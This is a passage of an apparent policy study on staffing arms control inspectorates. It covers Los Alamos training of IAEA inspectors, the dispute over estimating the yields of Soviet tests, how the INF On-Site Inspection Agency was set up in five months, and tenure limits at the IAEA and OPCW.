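New inspectors train for several months in Vienna and then for two weeks at Los Alamos. After lectures on the physics, they spend most of the Los Alamos course taking measurements. *Los Alamos* (Rosenberg and Eaton, 2016) lists what they measure: pure and impure plutonium from fuel that spent different lengths of time in a reactor, uranium at several levels of enrichment, and a fresh fuel assembly. Some of this material is of a kind that an inspector should never find in a peaceful programme. The inspectors at Yongbyon were uneasy because they knew what a normal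 plant looked like, and the course gives inspectors a similar familiarity with nuclear material.

Even with the equipment, inspectors need judgement. *Experts training experts* (Gibson, 2026) describes an advanced class in which an instructor hands over a container that may or may not hold plutonium, shows the students a confusing gamma-ray reading and asks what they would do next. For the final exam that NPR watched, eight inspectors got the inventory of a fictional plant and 12 unmarked items to check against it. The instructors had removed the declarations for several items and set other traps, which they would not reveal.

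This course would be hard to teach elsewhere. The teachers include people who designed the instruments, and the training building has a wide range of real uranium and plutonium. The building also has relatively light security, so a class that includes foreigners can run from 8:30 to 5:00. *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that instructors learn about problems in the field by talking to students while the detectors collect data, and that some students later join the laboratory.

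Laboratory experts also travel to the IAEA and to plants. Rosenberg and Eaton counted about 25 Los Alamos employees who had taken posts at the IAEA in the previous ten years, with about ten in Vienna at any one time. They took leave from the laboratory for one to seven years, and the United States paid for most of them. Menlove, who developed 20 or 30 systems now in use around the world, says most began with a visit to a plant to find out what the problem was.

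### How many inspectors has Los Alamos trained?

The published figures range from 800 to 7,000, largely because they cover different groups of people. *50 years of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program at LANL* (Ruch, Geist and colleagues, 2024) is the source for the first row below and for the 2023 totals for courses and participants. The 1980 figure is from Smith, the 2016 figures are from Rosenberg and Eaton, and the number of inspectors by 2023 is from Summerscales.

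| Date | Courses held | Everyone trained | IAEA inspectors trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first course, 1973 | 1 | 20 | None |
| 1980 | Not given | Nearly 700 | Not given |
| 2016 | More than 320 | More than 5,600 | More than 800 |
| 2023 | More than 400 | About 7,000 | More than 1,000 |

So only about one participant in seven was an IAEA inspector. The rest included regulators, plant staff and students, and the total may count people who took several courses more than once. The figure of 800 inspectors is plausible. Los Alamos had held the basic inspectors' course about 60 times by 2016, which would mean about 13 inspectors per class, and Gibson gives the usual class size as 10 to 25. IAEA inspectors began attending in 1974, and their own course started in 1980. Some accounts say that every new inspector since then has taken it, but Ruch and colleagues, who run the programme, say "nearly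 every".

In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos marks 60 years of safeguards at anniversary symposium* (2026), a State Department official credits the laboratory with educating about 7,000 safeguards professionals over 60 years. That figure can mislead because it appears to be the total for all course participants, and the courses have run for 53 years, not 60. At the same event, a laboratory employee said the laboratory might have to train 7,000 people in a decade if nuclear power grows as expected. Los Alamos's *Safeguards and Security Training Courses* lists classes in November and December 2026 and more in 2027.

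Nearly all of this evidence comes from Los Alamos, and attendance does not show how much the course improves inspectors' measurements. Still, the IAEA has kept sending people for more than 50 years, and its current head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, took the course in 1985.

### The dispute over Soviet tests

The laboratories' safeguards work helped to stop other countries from building weapons, but the proposed limits on nuclear testing applied to the laboratories' own work. The sharpest dispute concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries observed it from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990.

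Any seismic network could detect an explosion that large. The difficulty was to tell 150 kilotons from, for example, 200. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the method. Analysts average the magnitude $M$ over many stations and find the yield $Y$ from a formula like those of 1959, with one added term:

$$M = A + B\log_{10} Y + \text{bias correction}.$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ came from tests of known yield, mainly in Nevada. The bias correction was necessary because hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through more easily, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known this since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of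 300 kilotons.

In 1976 the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. The next year the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. That may be sensible for someone who wants early warning of a violation, but it is a poor basis for an accusation because it makes legal tests near the limit look illegal.

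From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best estimate of the correction for geology, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than chance would produce if every test had been legal. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had also traced the accusations to a failure to allow properly for geology. But Arms Control Wonk's *Seismology, Schmeizology* (2007), a blog post critical of the government, names two seismologists who supported the charge.

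The argument was also about what officials meant when they said seismic estimates were accurate to within "a factor of two". If the true yield is 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates should fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of appearing as 150 or less. It has about the same chance of appearing as more than 600, and a government planning to cheat cannot choose which way the error will go.

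Monitors could also have reduced the error. Explosions produce several kinds of seismic wave, and if the random errors in measuring them are independent, combining the measurements makes the result more accurate. With $Z$ methods that each have an uncertainty factor $K$, the combined factor is

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}.$$

Combining two independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. But the United States needed stations inside the Soviet Union to use all three kinds of seismic wave well, and it needed data from Soviet tests of known yield to remove the bias in its estimates. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data after both sides ratified it. Senators gave the uncertainty as a reason to delay ratification, and the delay helped to preserve it.

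### CORRTEX

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate verification so that it relied on an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second, which shows how quickly the shock wave is spreading. A larger explosion drives a faster wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from the wave's speed, using a formula based on earlier American tests.

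The Reagan administration said that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. That estimate applied to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock in which the United States had tested, although officials often left out the condition about rock. At around 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changed the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

Analysts also had to decide which part of the recording to use. Piledriver, an American test in granite, had a yield of 62 kilotons. When analysts averaged the CORRTEX results over a window of 4.5 milliseconds, they got 110 kilotons, and with a window of 3.7 milliseconds they got 60. Choosing the right window took experience of similar explosions in similar rock, which in the United States meant experience in the weapons programme.

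Experience with nuclear tests is a large part of the laboratories' case for a central role, because people without it would struggle to measure a test from ten metres away. Government witnesses added that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet test site and were extrapolating from other places, which was partly true. Measuring with a cable beside the bomb also avoids the error introduced by thousands of kilometres of rock between the explosion and a distant seismometer.

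Critics replied that the comparison was unfair because CORRTEX needed detailed knowledge of the rock, and the same knowledge would have improved the seismic estimates too. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. Administration witnesses called the study flawed, but when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for their technical evidence, they supplied none. A later comparison used seismic waves recorded in Norway to estimate the yields of four Soviet tests. All four estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the yields Soviet scientists had published, although this was a small sample.

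CORRTEX also could not help verify a complete ban. It worked only if the country conducting the test let someone drill a hole next to the bomb, which a country testing in secret would not do. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior arms control post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage, because monitoring legal tests took time away from preparing for a ban.

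### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments agreed to compare the methods on real explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each held one nuclear test at its own site while the other's scientists measured the yield there. This was the first chance for scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories to meet and work together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Before the tests, Los Alamos showed the Soviet delegation one of its CORRTEX trailers in Nevada. American military transports flew equipment across the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that American participants were surprised by how well the technical teams cooperated. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the monitoring.

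Its result embarrassed the Americans. Press reports said that CORRTEX had measured between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. The State Department insisted that the test had complied with the treaty, and it may well have been right. Van der Vink and Paine accept that the reading was within CORRTEX's claimed error, since a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 could easily give 163 kilotons for a 140-kiloton test. But critics had argued for years that the same was true of Soviet tests, because some readings above the limit are normal when a country tests close to it.

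The experiment still helped to end the dispute. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits it with making possible the new verification rules that brought the treaty into force in 1990. Diplomats could not have held the experiment without weapons scientists who knew how to drill the holes, place the cables and interpret the results, and whom each government trusted at its test site.

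### Advice from an interested party

Van der Vink and Paine blame the long delay on a conflict of interest, because the institutions that had to judge whether a test limit was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. The laboratories had an interest in continued testing because they used underground tests to confirm that new designs worked. They had also advised on verification from the beginning. In 1958, for example, Harold Brown of Livermore helped calculate the 650 stations for the American delegation.

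The evidence against the laboratories is weaker than this suggests. Most of the misleading statements that van der Vink and Paine document came from the Pentagon, the White House and the arms control agency. An Air Force panel chose the low bias correction. One piece of laboratory testimony even made the alleged violations look less serious. In 1987 the director of Livermore told senators that American tests before the 1976 deadline had provided the data for several new high-yield warheads, and that the laboratory assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. If so, the Soviet Union would have gained little from a few tests slightly above the limit.

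The critics had interests too. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site, and van der Vink worked for a university consortium that was building a larger network there. Their technical arguments are still strong, and the Office of Technology Assessment reached similar conclusions about the two methods.

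A small group's control of the data may have done more harm than any one employer's bias. The seismologist Lynn Sykes joined the US team negotiating the threshold treaty in 1974. He recalls in Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that two people controlled almost all the information on how to convert seismic readings into Soviet yields, and that both seemed determined to prevent a complete test ban. This is one participant's memory, but the government did keep important data secret. The Soviet Union had given it the yields of six Soviet tests, and it refused to publish them. According to Paine's colleague Thomas Cochran, a Soviet minister had said that Moscow did not object to publication. A lawsuit to obtain the data failed.

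The rules for federally funded centres do not deal with this problem well. They require a centre to be objective and free of organisational conflicts of interest, and they forbid it to use its privileged access to compete with private companies for federal research contracts. But a laboratory can obey that ban and still get most of its income from the activity that a treaty would restrict.

Housing verifiers with weapons designers gave the United States and the IAEA instruments, real material to train on and specialists who stayed for decades. Providing these separately would have been very expensive. The conflict of interest hardly affected the work, because a laboratory that designs American bombs has no obvious reason to teach an inspector to mismeasure another country's plutonium. The arrangement did make the IAEA somewhat less independent, since it came to rely on one member state's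 weapons laboratory for essential training.

Relying on the weapons laboratories was a bigger problem when the government asked whether it could verify limits on its own weapons, because it then needed a second opinion from people who did not depend on testing. It could get one in the 1980s because two decades of funding had produced many seismologists at universities and the Geological Survey. They had their own records of Soviet explosions and could show that the accusations against the Soviet Union were weak. Even so, the government did not soften the accusations until 1990.

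## How was a missile inspectorate staffed in five months?

The United States assembled its first missile inspectorate in about five months, whereas test-ban seismology took most of a decade to mature. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in all. Each side could send inspectors to the other's bases to count the missiles and watch their destruction. American officers had almost no practice at this. In 1987 they had carried out a single inspection under an earlier agreement on military exercises, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. The new On-Site Inspection Agency got its first director on 1 February 1988, and its first team inspected a site at Rechitsa in the Soviet Union on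 1 July.

The agency could move this fast because the armed forces already employed people who spoke Russian, knew the Soviet military or had operated similar missiles. The work was also fairly simple, since inspectors mostly counted and measured large objects that the Soviets had listed.

### Why the Pentagon got the job

A week before the INF Treaty was signed, a task force of ten officers under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel began designing an inspectorate. According to the inspectorate's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), Daniel remembered having "no people for a new agency, no structure" and no money.

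The task force first had to decide where to put the new body. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was an obvious candidate, but it had only 188 people and a budget of $29 million. Early estimates for the inspectorate ran to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, so taking it on would have tripled the arms control agency's staff and quintupled its budget. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people, and the task force expected that it would have to lend most of the inspectors anyway. The service chiefs also worried about Soviet inspectors walking around their bases. The inspectorate went to the Defense Department, but the State Department and the arms control agency, which had both wanted a larger role, each got to supply one of its deputy directors.

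President Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the agency on 15 January 1988. The director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, started on 1 February, and about 40 staff joined him a week later in a large vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters. Some experts thought the treaty might take effect by 1 April, which would have put the first inspections in early May, less than 90 days away. The agency had five months to prepare only because the Senate did not approve the treaty until 27 May.

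### Twenty team chiefs

Lajoie had commanded a battalion, served as an attaché (a military officer posted to an embassy) in Moscow and Paris, and run the small American mission that observed Soviet forces in East Germany. He spoke Russian and French. His first important decision was to give a great deal of authority to the officers who would lead the inspection teams.

A team inside the Soviet Union would have no direct contact with Washington, so its chief would have to settle treaty disputes on the spot, decide when to begin and end the inspection within the treaty's time limits, and sign the official report. Lajoie had no time to write full procedures or a full training programme, so he looked for people who could manage without them. He interviewed and picked each chief himself. He wanted officers who knew the Soviet environment, he told Harahan, but "mostly, I wanted somebody whose judgment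 I could trust". Most of the first 20 had at least 15 years of service, an advanced degree, good Russian and experience of commanding small units. The source is an official history and may flatter the people in it, but these career facts are easy to check.

The chiefs then helped to test and choose everyone else. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, a talk from about a year into the inspections, describes a typical team of ten:

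- The chief was usually a lieutenant colonel or a naval commander.
- The deputy was nearly always a civilian official, probably with some expertise on the Soviet Union.
- Two members were military linguists.
- Some were young officers and sergeants from American missile units, who knew how such a unit works.
- The rest were technical specialists and analysts from other government agencies.

The missile crews were available because the treaty was abolishing their units. Lajoie thought the crews made a unique contribution, but he considered the chief more important than any specialist, including one who had studied the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, for a dozen years.

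By mid-March the agency had identified about 200 people, including the 20 chiefs and 50 escorts to accompany Soviet inspectors at American sites. Most of them took an initial course taught by treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior policy officials. Support and logistics staff were harder to find. Within weeks the agency was seriously short of them, and a normal working week was 60 to 70 hours. One naval commander's job was to persuade the armed services to release more Russian speakers, missile specialists and administrators. In Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*, the former Marine officer Scott Ritter recalls volunteering for counterintelligence work at the agency when he knew almost nothing about it. His boss was away for a few months, which left him in charge.

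The agency also borrowed most of what it needed besides people. Under the treaty, an escort team had nine hours to get Soviet inspectors to whichever site they named. Leasing aircraft would have cost more than $50 million a year, so the Air Force's transport command agreed to fly the teams. The Defense Intelligence College ran the training, another defence agency provided logistics, and air bases near Frankfurt and Tokyo served as staging posts. Robert Yablonski, one of the senior escorts, remembered that the agency owned no resources but had the authority to influence the people who did. An inspectorate outside the Pentagon would probably have found it much harder to borrow this support.

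### Practice inspections

Lajoie wanted a full rehearsal at each of the 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe that Soviet inspectors could visit. Two of his colonels recommended a delay, partly because several team chiefs were not yet available. He refused because he thought the rehearsals were the key to being ready and the Senate might vote within weeks. The rehearsals began in April (the 7th in Harahan's text, the 15th in the book's chronology) and continued until early June.

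In the rehearsals, the agency's own people played the Soviet inspectors. They spoke Russian, addressed only the escort team's chief and linguists, and usually went over the whole site twice. By the end, nearly all the inspectors and escorts had taken part in at least one rehearsal, except those going to permanent posts at missile factories. Yablonski thought it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the treaty took effect.

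Lajoie told the Los Angeles Times (*The Moscow Summit*) that the bases had put too many guards too close to the visitors, which gave the wrong impression. By late May, 300 government employees had been practising for three months and had rehearsed what to do if a Soviet inspector asked to defect.

The rehearsals did not reveal every problem. When the first Soviet team reached the General Dynamics plant in San Diego on 3 July, its leader spoke no English and the American officer who met him spoke no Russian. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*, a company official with elementary Russian had to greet the visitors.

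The linguists who went to the Soviet Union had also been anxious. Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant, had taken part in two practice inspections but still feared that she would not know the technical vocabulary. In an interview reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, she told the agency's historian that her preparation was adequate because there were fewer technical terms than she had expected. She went on 34 inspections in two years.

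### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The agency was least ready for the permanent watch on a missile factory, which negotiators had added at the last moment, leaving the details for later. The factory, at Votkinsk near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. One stage of the SS-25 differed from a stage of the SS-20 by no more than six inches, so the inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25. The treaty allowed up to 30 Americans to live outside the plant. Five officers from the agency supervised the post, but most of the team were civilian specialists from a contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

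The plan relied on scales, infrared sensors, cameras and a giant X-ray machine. In *A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today*, Ritter (2019) recalls that he and the rest of the advance team arrived with little more than clipboards and tape measures. The data centre took nearly ten months to install. The team gave up on the rail scales because they were too complex to maintain. The X-ray machine did not scan its first missile until after a diplomatic row in March 1990, some 20 months after the inspectors arrived.

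In the meantime, the inspectors squeezed into railcars to measure the missile canisters, and eight times a year they had the Soviets open one. The equipment may have been more than the job needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) reported that the Americans used 28 television cameras at Votkinsk, while the Soviet team watching a rocket motor plant in Utah used four. The Americans checked vehicle sizes with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, and the Soviets used a long black-and-white striped pole. In this case, skilled people could make up for late equipment because a tape measure was a workable substitute.

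### The Soviet inspectorate

The Soviet Union gave its inspections to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an office in the defence ministry that exchanged official messages with Washington. Its chief, Major General Vladimir Medvedev, had helped prepare the treaty documents in Geneva. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* identifies him as a general of the missile forces. The government assigned the centre the work in the autumn of 1987, while negotiators were still finishing the treaty, according to his account in the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, an extract from the agency's official history. The centre handled messages, inspections and escorts together. Medvedev thought this was better than the American arrangement, in which the State Department ran the message centre.

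Medvedev described his inspectors as highly skilled specialists, "mainly missilemen", with long service. Most were senior officers, the translators were younger, and the average age was a little over 40. He was speaking to the defence ministry's newspaper, which was unlikely to print anything unflattering, but his description is believable because the Soviet missile forces were a natural place to find such people. Both governments relied on mid-career officers, though Lajoie emphasised knowledge of the other country more, and Medvedev seems to have emphasised knowledge of missiles more.

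Medvedev needed more escorts, because the Americans had about 130 sites to inspect and the Soviets only 31. On the day of Lajoie's talk, 87 Americans were inspecting in the Soviet Union and 41 Soviet inspectors were at American bases. The Soviet side held its own practice inspections, renovated living quarters at many missile sites and put up new buildings for the American teams at six sites where it would destroy missiles.

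Medvedev and Lajoie, who headed the two inspectorates, also led their countries' delegations at technical talks in the spring of 1988. They settled more than a hundred practical questions, such as how aircraft would refuel and which measuring equipment the inspectors could bring. This let them write many of their own working rules before the inspectors set out.

### Counting and measuring

In the first 60 days, the busiest period, the American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites, or about two a day. Some accounts give a total of 133, probably because several sites could share one location and some authors count sites rather than visits.

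On these visits the inspectors checked the Soviet Union's declaration of 5,439 missiles, launchers and other items, which gave the location and dimensions of each type. A team under the naval commander John Williams went to six Soviet sites, randomly picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of related equipment of each type, and measured them. Its measurements became the standard for every later American inspection. An ordinary team had 24 hours at a base to count the items there and compare them with the declaration.

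"Most of this is not complicated," Lajoie told his audience. The missiles were large and easy to recognise, and his inspectors sent their findings to Washington, where other people judged compliance. Inspectors could visit only the sites on the list, so finding a missile hidden elsewhere was a job for satellites, and Lajoie considered national technical means "by far the more crucial capability". His view fits the first year, when each side alleged about half a dozen minor violations, most involving a stray training missile or launcher that satellites had spotted. The treaty's complete ban also made checking easier, because even one missile left after the destruction deadline would be a violation. Under a treaty that limits numbers, inspectors have to work out whether each weapon they see fits under the limit.

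The Soviets also helped. McKenna was surprised at how far they went to show that they were complying. At Yongbyon, by contrast, inspectors had to recognise a reprocessing plant that the North Koreans called a laboratory.

The five months were spent finding and organising inspectors, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to train one. If the 20 team chiefs averaged 15 years of service, they had about 300 years between them. The United States had paid for that experience to spy on the Soviet Union, negotiate with it and aim missiles at it. A government that wanted AI inspectors as quickly would also need suitable people to borrow. Even then, it could not count on the same speed if the work required more than comparing objects with a list.

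### New treaties and new staff

Lajoie expected the agency to shrink. He said that without new treaties it would have "a very modest mission" within three years, and the post at Votkinsk would become a sleepy night watchman's job. But more treaties were coming, and in May 1990 President Bush told the agency to prepare for agreements on conventional forces, long-range nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and chemical weapons, none of which had yet taken effect.

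The staff figures in the table below come from Willford (1997), *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, except the 1994 figure, which comes from Harahan, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The 300 people practising in 1988 probably included specialists on loan from other agencies, so the lower figure of 241 at the end of 1990 may not mean that the agency's own staff shrank.

| Date | Staff | Main work behind the growth |
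|---|---|---|
| February 1988 | About 40 | INF Treaty |
| End of 1990 | 241 | INF inspections; early preparation for other treaties |
| End of 1991 | 517 | Preparation for the treaty on conventional forces; support for UN inspectors in Iraq |
| During 1992 | More than 600 | Conventional forces inspections; planning for observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty |
| 1994 | 760 | Preparation for START and the ban on chemical weapons |
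| End of 1996 | More than 840 | START inspections; arms control in Bosnia |

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe accounted for much of the jump in 1991. Signed by 22 countries in November 1990, it set ceilings on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment. The agency had many Russian speakers, but the treaty had six official languages, so it needed other linguists. It also needed more team chiefs and officers to deal with allied governments. Its European branch grew from 20 people to 120. *Poking and prying for peace*, a 1991 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, suggested that the agency might be the only part of the US military safe from budget cuts.

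This time the agency had longer to practise. It held about 100 mock inspections in Western Europe and the former Warsaw Pact countries over roughly a year, starting in May 1991. Some were joint exercises that American officers planned with the Soviet Union in December 1991 and held with Russia in early 1992. The treaty came into provisional effect in July 1992, and the agency carried out 44 real inspections in the first 120 days.

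START took even longer to take effect. The two presidents signed it in July 1991, but the collapse of the Soviet Union delayed it until December 1994. By then the agency was on its fifth round of mock inspections. The agency then carried out 73 real inspections in 120 days. The wait gave the teams plenty of practice, but the government had to keep people ready for a treaty that was not yet in force. An agency that hires for each new treaty may also find that the work soon ends. After the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect in December 1990, foreign teams monitored only two American tests, one in 1991 and one in 1992, before both countries stopped testing.

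The agency also supplied trained people for other emergencies. In January 1992 the United States decided to send food and medicine to the former Soviet republics. General Colin Powell chose the agency to coordinate the deliveries because it had many Russian linguists and its staff knew the region. In less than three weeks, its teams were there preparing to distribute the aid.

In July 1996, after the war in Bosnia, inspectors from the agency and its British, French and German counterparts spent a week in Germany training more than 30 inspectors from the five parties to a regional arms control agreement. The parties led their own inspections under that agreement, and experienced foreign inspectors only assisted.

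## How do international inspectorates find and keep experts?

The On-Site Inspection Agency could start work in five months because one government already employed the people it needed. An international inspectorate has no army to borrow staff from, so it has to hire specialists from the states it inspects and share its posts among many nationalities. Some inspectorates also have to let people go after a fixed number of years. The IAEA keeps its professional staff for about nine years on average. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the worldwide ban on those weapons, makes nearly all its professionals leave after seven years, though its member states have been adding exceptions since 2014.

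### Recruits and contracts at the IAEA

In June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. These posts cover nuclear power and safety as well as safeguards. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) attributes the increase to tight budgets, which delayed recruitment. The agency had no general shortage of applicants, since each professional vacancy attracted an average of 142 applications.

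A new inspector gets a 36-month contract, according to the IAEA vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), and spends the first six months on a ten-module introductory course. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 11 new inspectors completed the course in the year to June 2025 and that another 11 began it in March. Staff train at Los Alamos and at other sites. That year the safeguards department ran 78 courses, including 34 outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear plants. It relied heavily on member states for the sites and the instructors.

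Many people stay well beyond their first contract. In the two years to June 2025, 249 professionals left a staff that averaged about 1,160, which implies an average stay of roughly nine years. These figures cover the whole agency, and inspectors may differ. Of the 1,136 professionals in post in June 2025, the agency expected that within seven years 277 would reach retirement age and another 83 would finish a final contract. Together, these two groups make up just under a third of the professionals, and others will resign.

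The IAEA also tries to widen the pool it hires from, because many member states have few people with nuclear experience. Since 1983 it has trained 191 young professionals from 75 states in safeguards. The programme now lasts nine months, and trainees are expected to go home and work in the field there. In 2024 the safeguards department began looking for donors to pay for up to 20 junior technical posts.

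### The arithmetic of turnover

Suppose an inspectorate has $S$ inspectors who stay for $T$ years on average. To remain the same size, it needs

$$\frac{S}{T}$$

recruits a year. If each recruit spends the first $t$ years in training, the share of the staff who are fully trained at any time is

$$\frac{T-t}{T}.$$

The table applies this to 200 inspectors who each need a year's training. The last column assumes that recruitment is steady and everyone stays equally long, so the average inspector is halfway through their time in the job.

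| Average stay | Recruits needed each year | Share of staff trained | Average time since joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67 | 67% | 1.5 years |
| 7 years | 29 | 86% | 3.5 years |
| 10 years | 20 | 90% | 5 years |
| 20 years | 10 | 95% | 10 years |

A three-year stay is very expensive because a third of the payroll goes to people who are still learning. Extending the stay from seven years to 20 increases the number of trained staff only slightly, but it nearly triples average experience. For comparison, most of the first American missile inspection chiefs had at least 15 years of relevant service. An inspectorate with short tenures can have experienced staff only if they gained their experience elsewhere.

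Hiring such people also shortens training. If training takes six months and staff stay three years, 83% of them are trained at any given time, nearly as many as if training took a year and staff stayed seven.

Some inspectors would also leave before reaching a seven-year limit. If one in 20 resigned each year, the average stay would fall to about six years, and the inspectorate would need about 33 recruits a year instead of 29.

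### Why the OPCW limits service

In July 1999, two years after the chemical weapons ban took effect, the OPCW's member states declared it a "non-career organisation" and adopted a tenure limit, which caps how long a person may work there. An inspector might start on a two-year contract with six months' probation, as in the OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector* (2017), and could renew up to a total of seven years. A more recent OPCW notice, *Inspector (P-3)*, listed pay of about $8,700 a month.

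One reason to limit tenure is to keep posts moving between countries. According to the OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010), the organisation had 326 professional staff on fixed-term contracts in February 2010, from 76 countries. Western Europe and its allies held 39% of the posts, Africa 11% and Latin America 6%. If everyone had been subject to the limit and stayed the full seven years, about 47 posts would have opened each year. Countries with few nationals on the staff would then have had a regular chance to compete, whereas under a career system they might have waited decades.

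A limit on how long staff can serve can also bring in newer skills. The OPCW's first inspectors spent much of their time watching states destroy declared weapons. Its staff have since investigated the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere, which takes different skills.

The effect of term limits on independence is harder to judge. With a limit, no government can expect its national to hold an important post for 20 years. But an inspector who must leave within seven years may hope to return to a job with that same government, and so has more reason than a permanent employee to avoid annoying it.

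### The first departures

The OPCW hired many of its first staff at about the same time, and some of them had negotiated the treaty in Geneva. This made the limit more disruptive than the formula would suggest, because the formula is based on people joining, and therefore leaving, at a steady rate. With a seven-year limit, an organisation that hired all its staff in its first year would lose them all in its eighth.

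The OPCW (2003) adopted a decision on its tenure policy in April 2003, and departures began that year. A US diplomatic cable from mid-2003 (WikiLeaks, 2003) describes a plan to let 16 inspectors go that year and recruit 25 to 30. The extra recruits were to replace people who had left for other reasons.

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (October 2003) reported the verification division's calculation that the changes would make verification up to 11% less effective. The speech did not explain the calculation, but the figure is believable because 25 to 30 newcomers would make up 13% to 15% of an inspectorate of 200, and they would need time to become fully useful.

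Member states had also ordered the departures without funding them, so the director-general asked to use a cash surplus from 2001 to pay for people to leave and for others to replace them. The OPCW's small personnel office could not keep up. Some staff appealed, and an internal appeals body asked the director-general to suspend the dismissals until an international labour tribunal had ruled. He replied that only the member states could suspend the policy. Meanwhile, he proposed raising the number of industry inspections that year from 132 to 150.

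The OPCW tried to reduce the damage from turnover by keeping some inspectors on call and shortening the gap between a person's departure and their replacement's arrival. Its director-general expected staffing to become more predictable after 2006.

### Exceptions to the seven-year rule

In December 2014 the OPCW let its director-general rehire former inspectors as an exception. Member states extended this permission in 2017 and renewed it in 2019, 2022 and 2024. In the 2019 decision, they called rehiring an important way of securing the expertise the inspectorate needed (OPCW, 2019). A rehired inspector may serve for at most three years, according to the OPCW vacancy notice *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*.

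The limit also applied to all other professionals except language staff, so a translator could make a career at the OPCW but a chemist could not. In 2023 the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama led five meetings on changing the limit. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) says that the vast majority of delegations supported modest changes. Some refused to allow general rehiring of former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. That November the OPCW (2023) therefore agreed only to extend a few contracts. By March 2025 opposition to rehiring had weakened enough for the OPCW (2025) to approve it on a trial basis, with a review in 2027.

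| Adopted | Who can benefit | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014, renewed four times | Former inspectors | Up to three years, after a break in service |
| November 2023 | Serving staff at the seven-year limit | One-year extensions, up to three; no more than 10 people at a time |
| March 2025 | Former staff in posts the director-general selects | Another seven years, once only, normally after a break of three years; no more than 20 people at a time |

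The last two exceptions cover at most 30 people at a time. If the professional staff is still about the size it was in 2010, 30 people would be around 9% of it.

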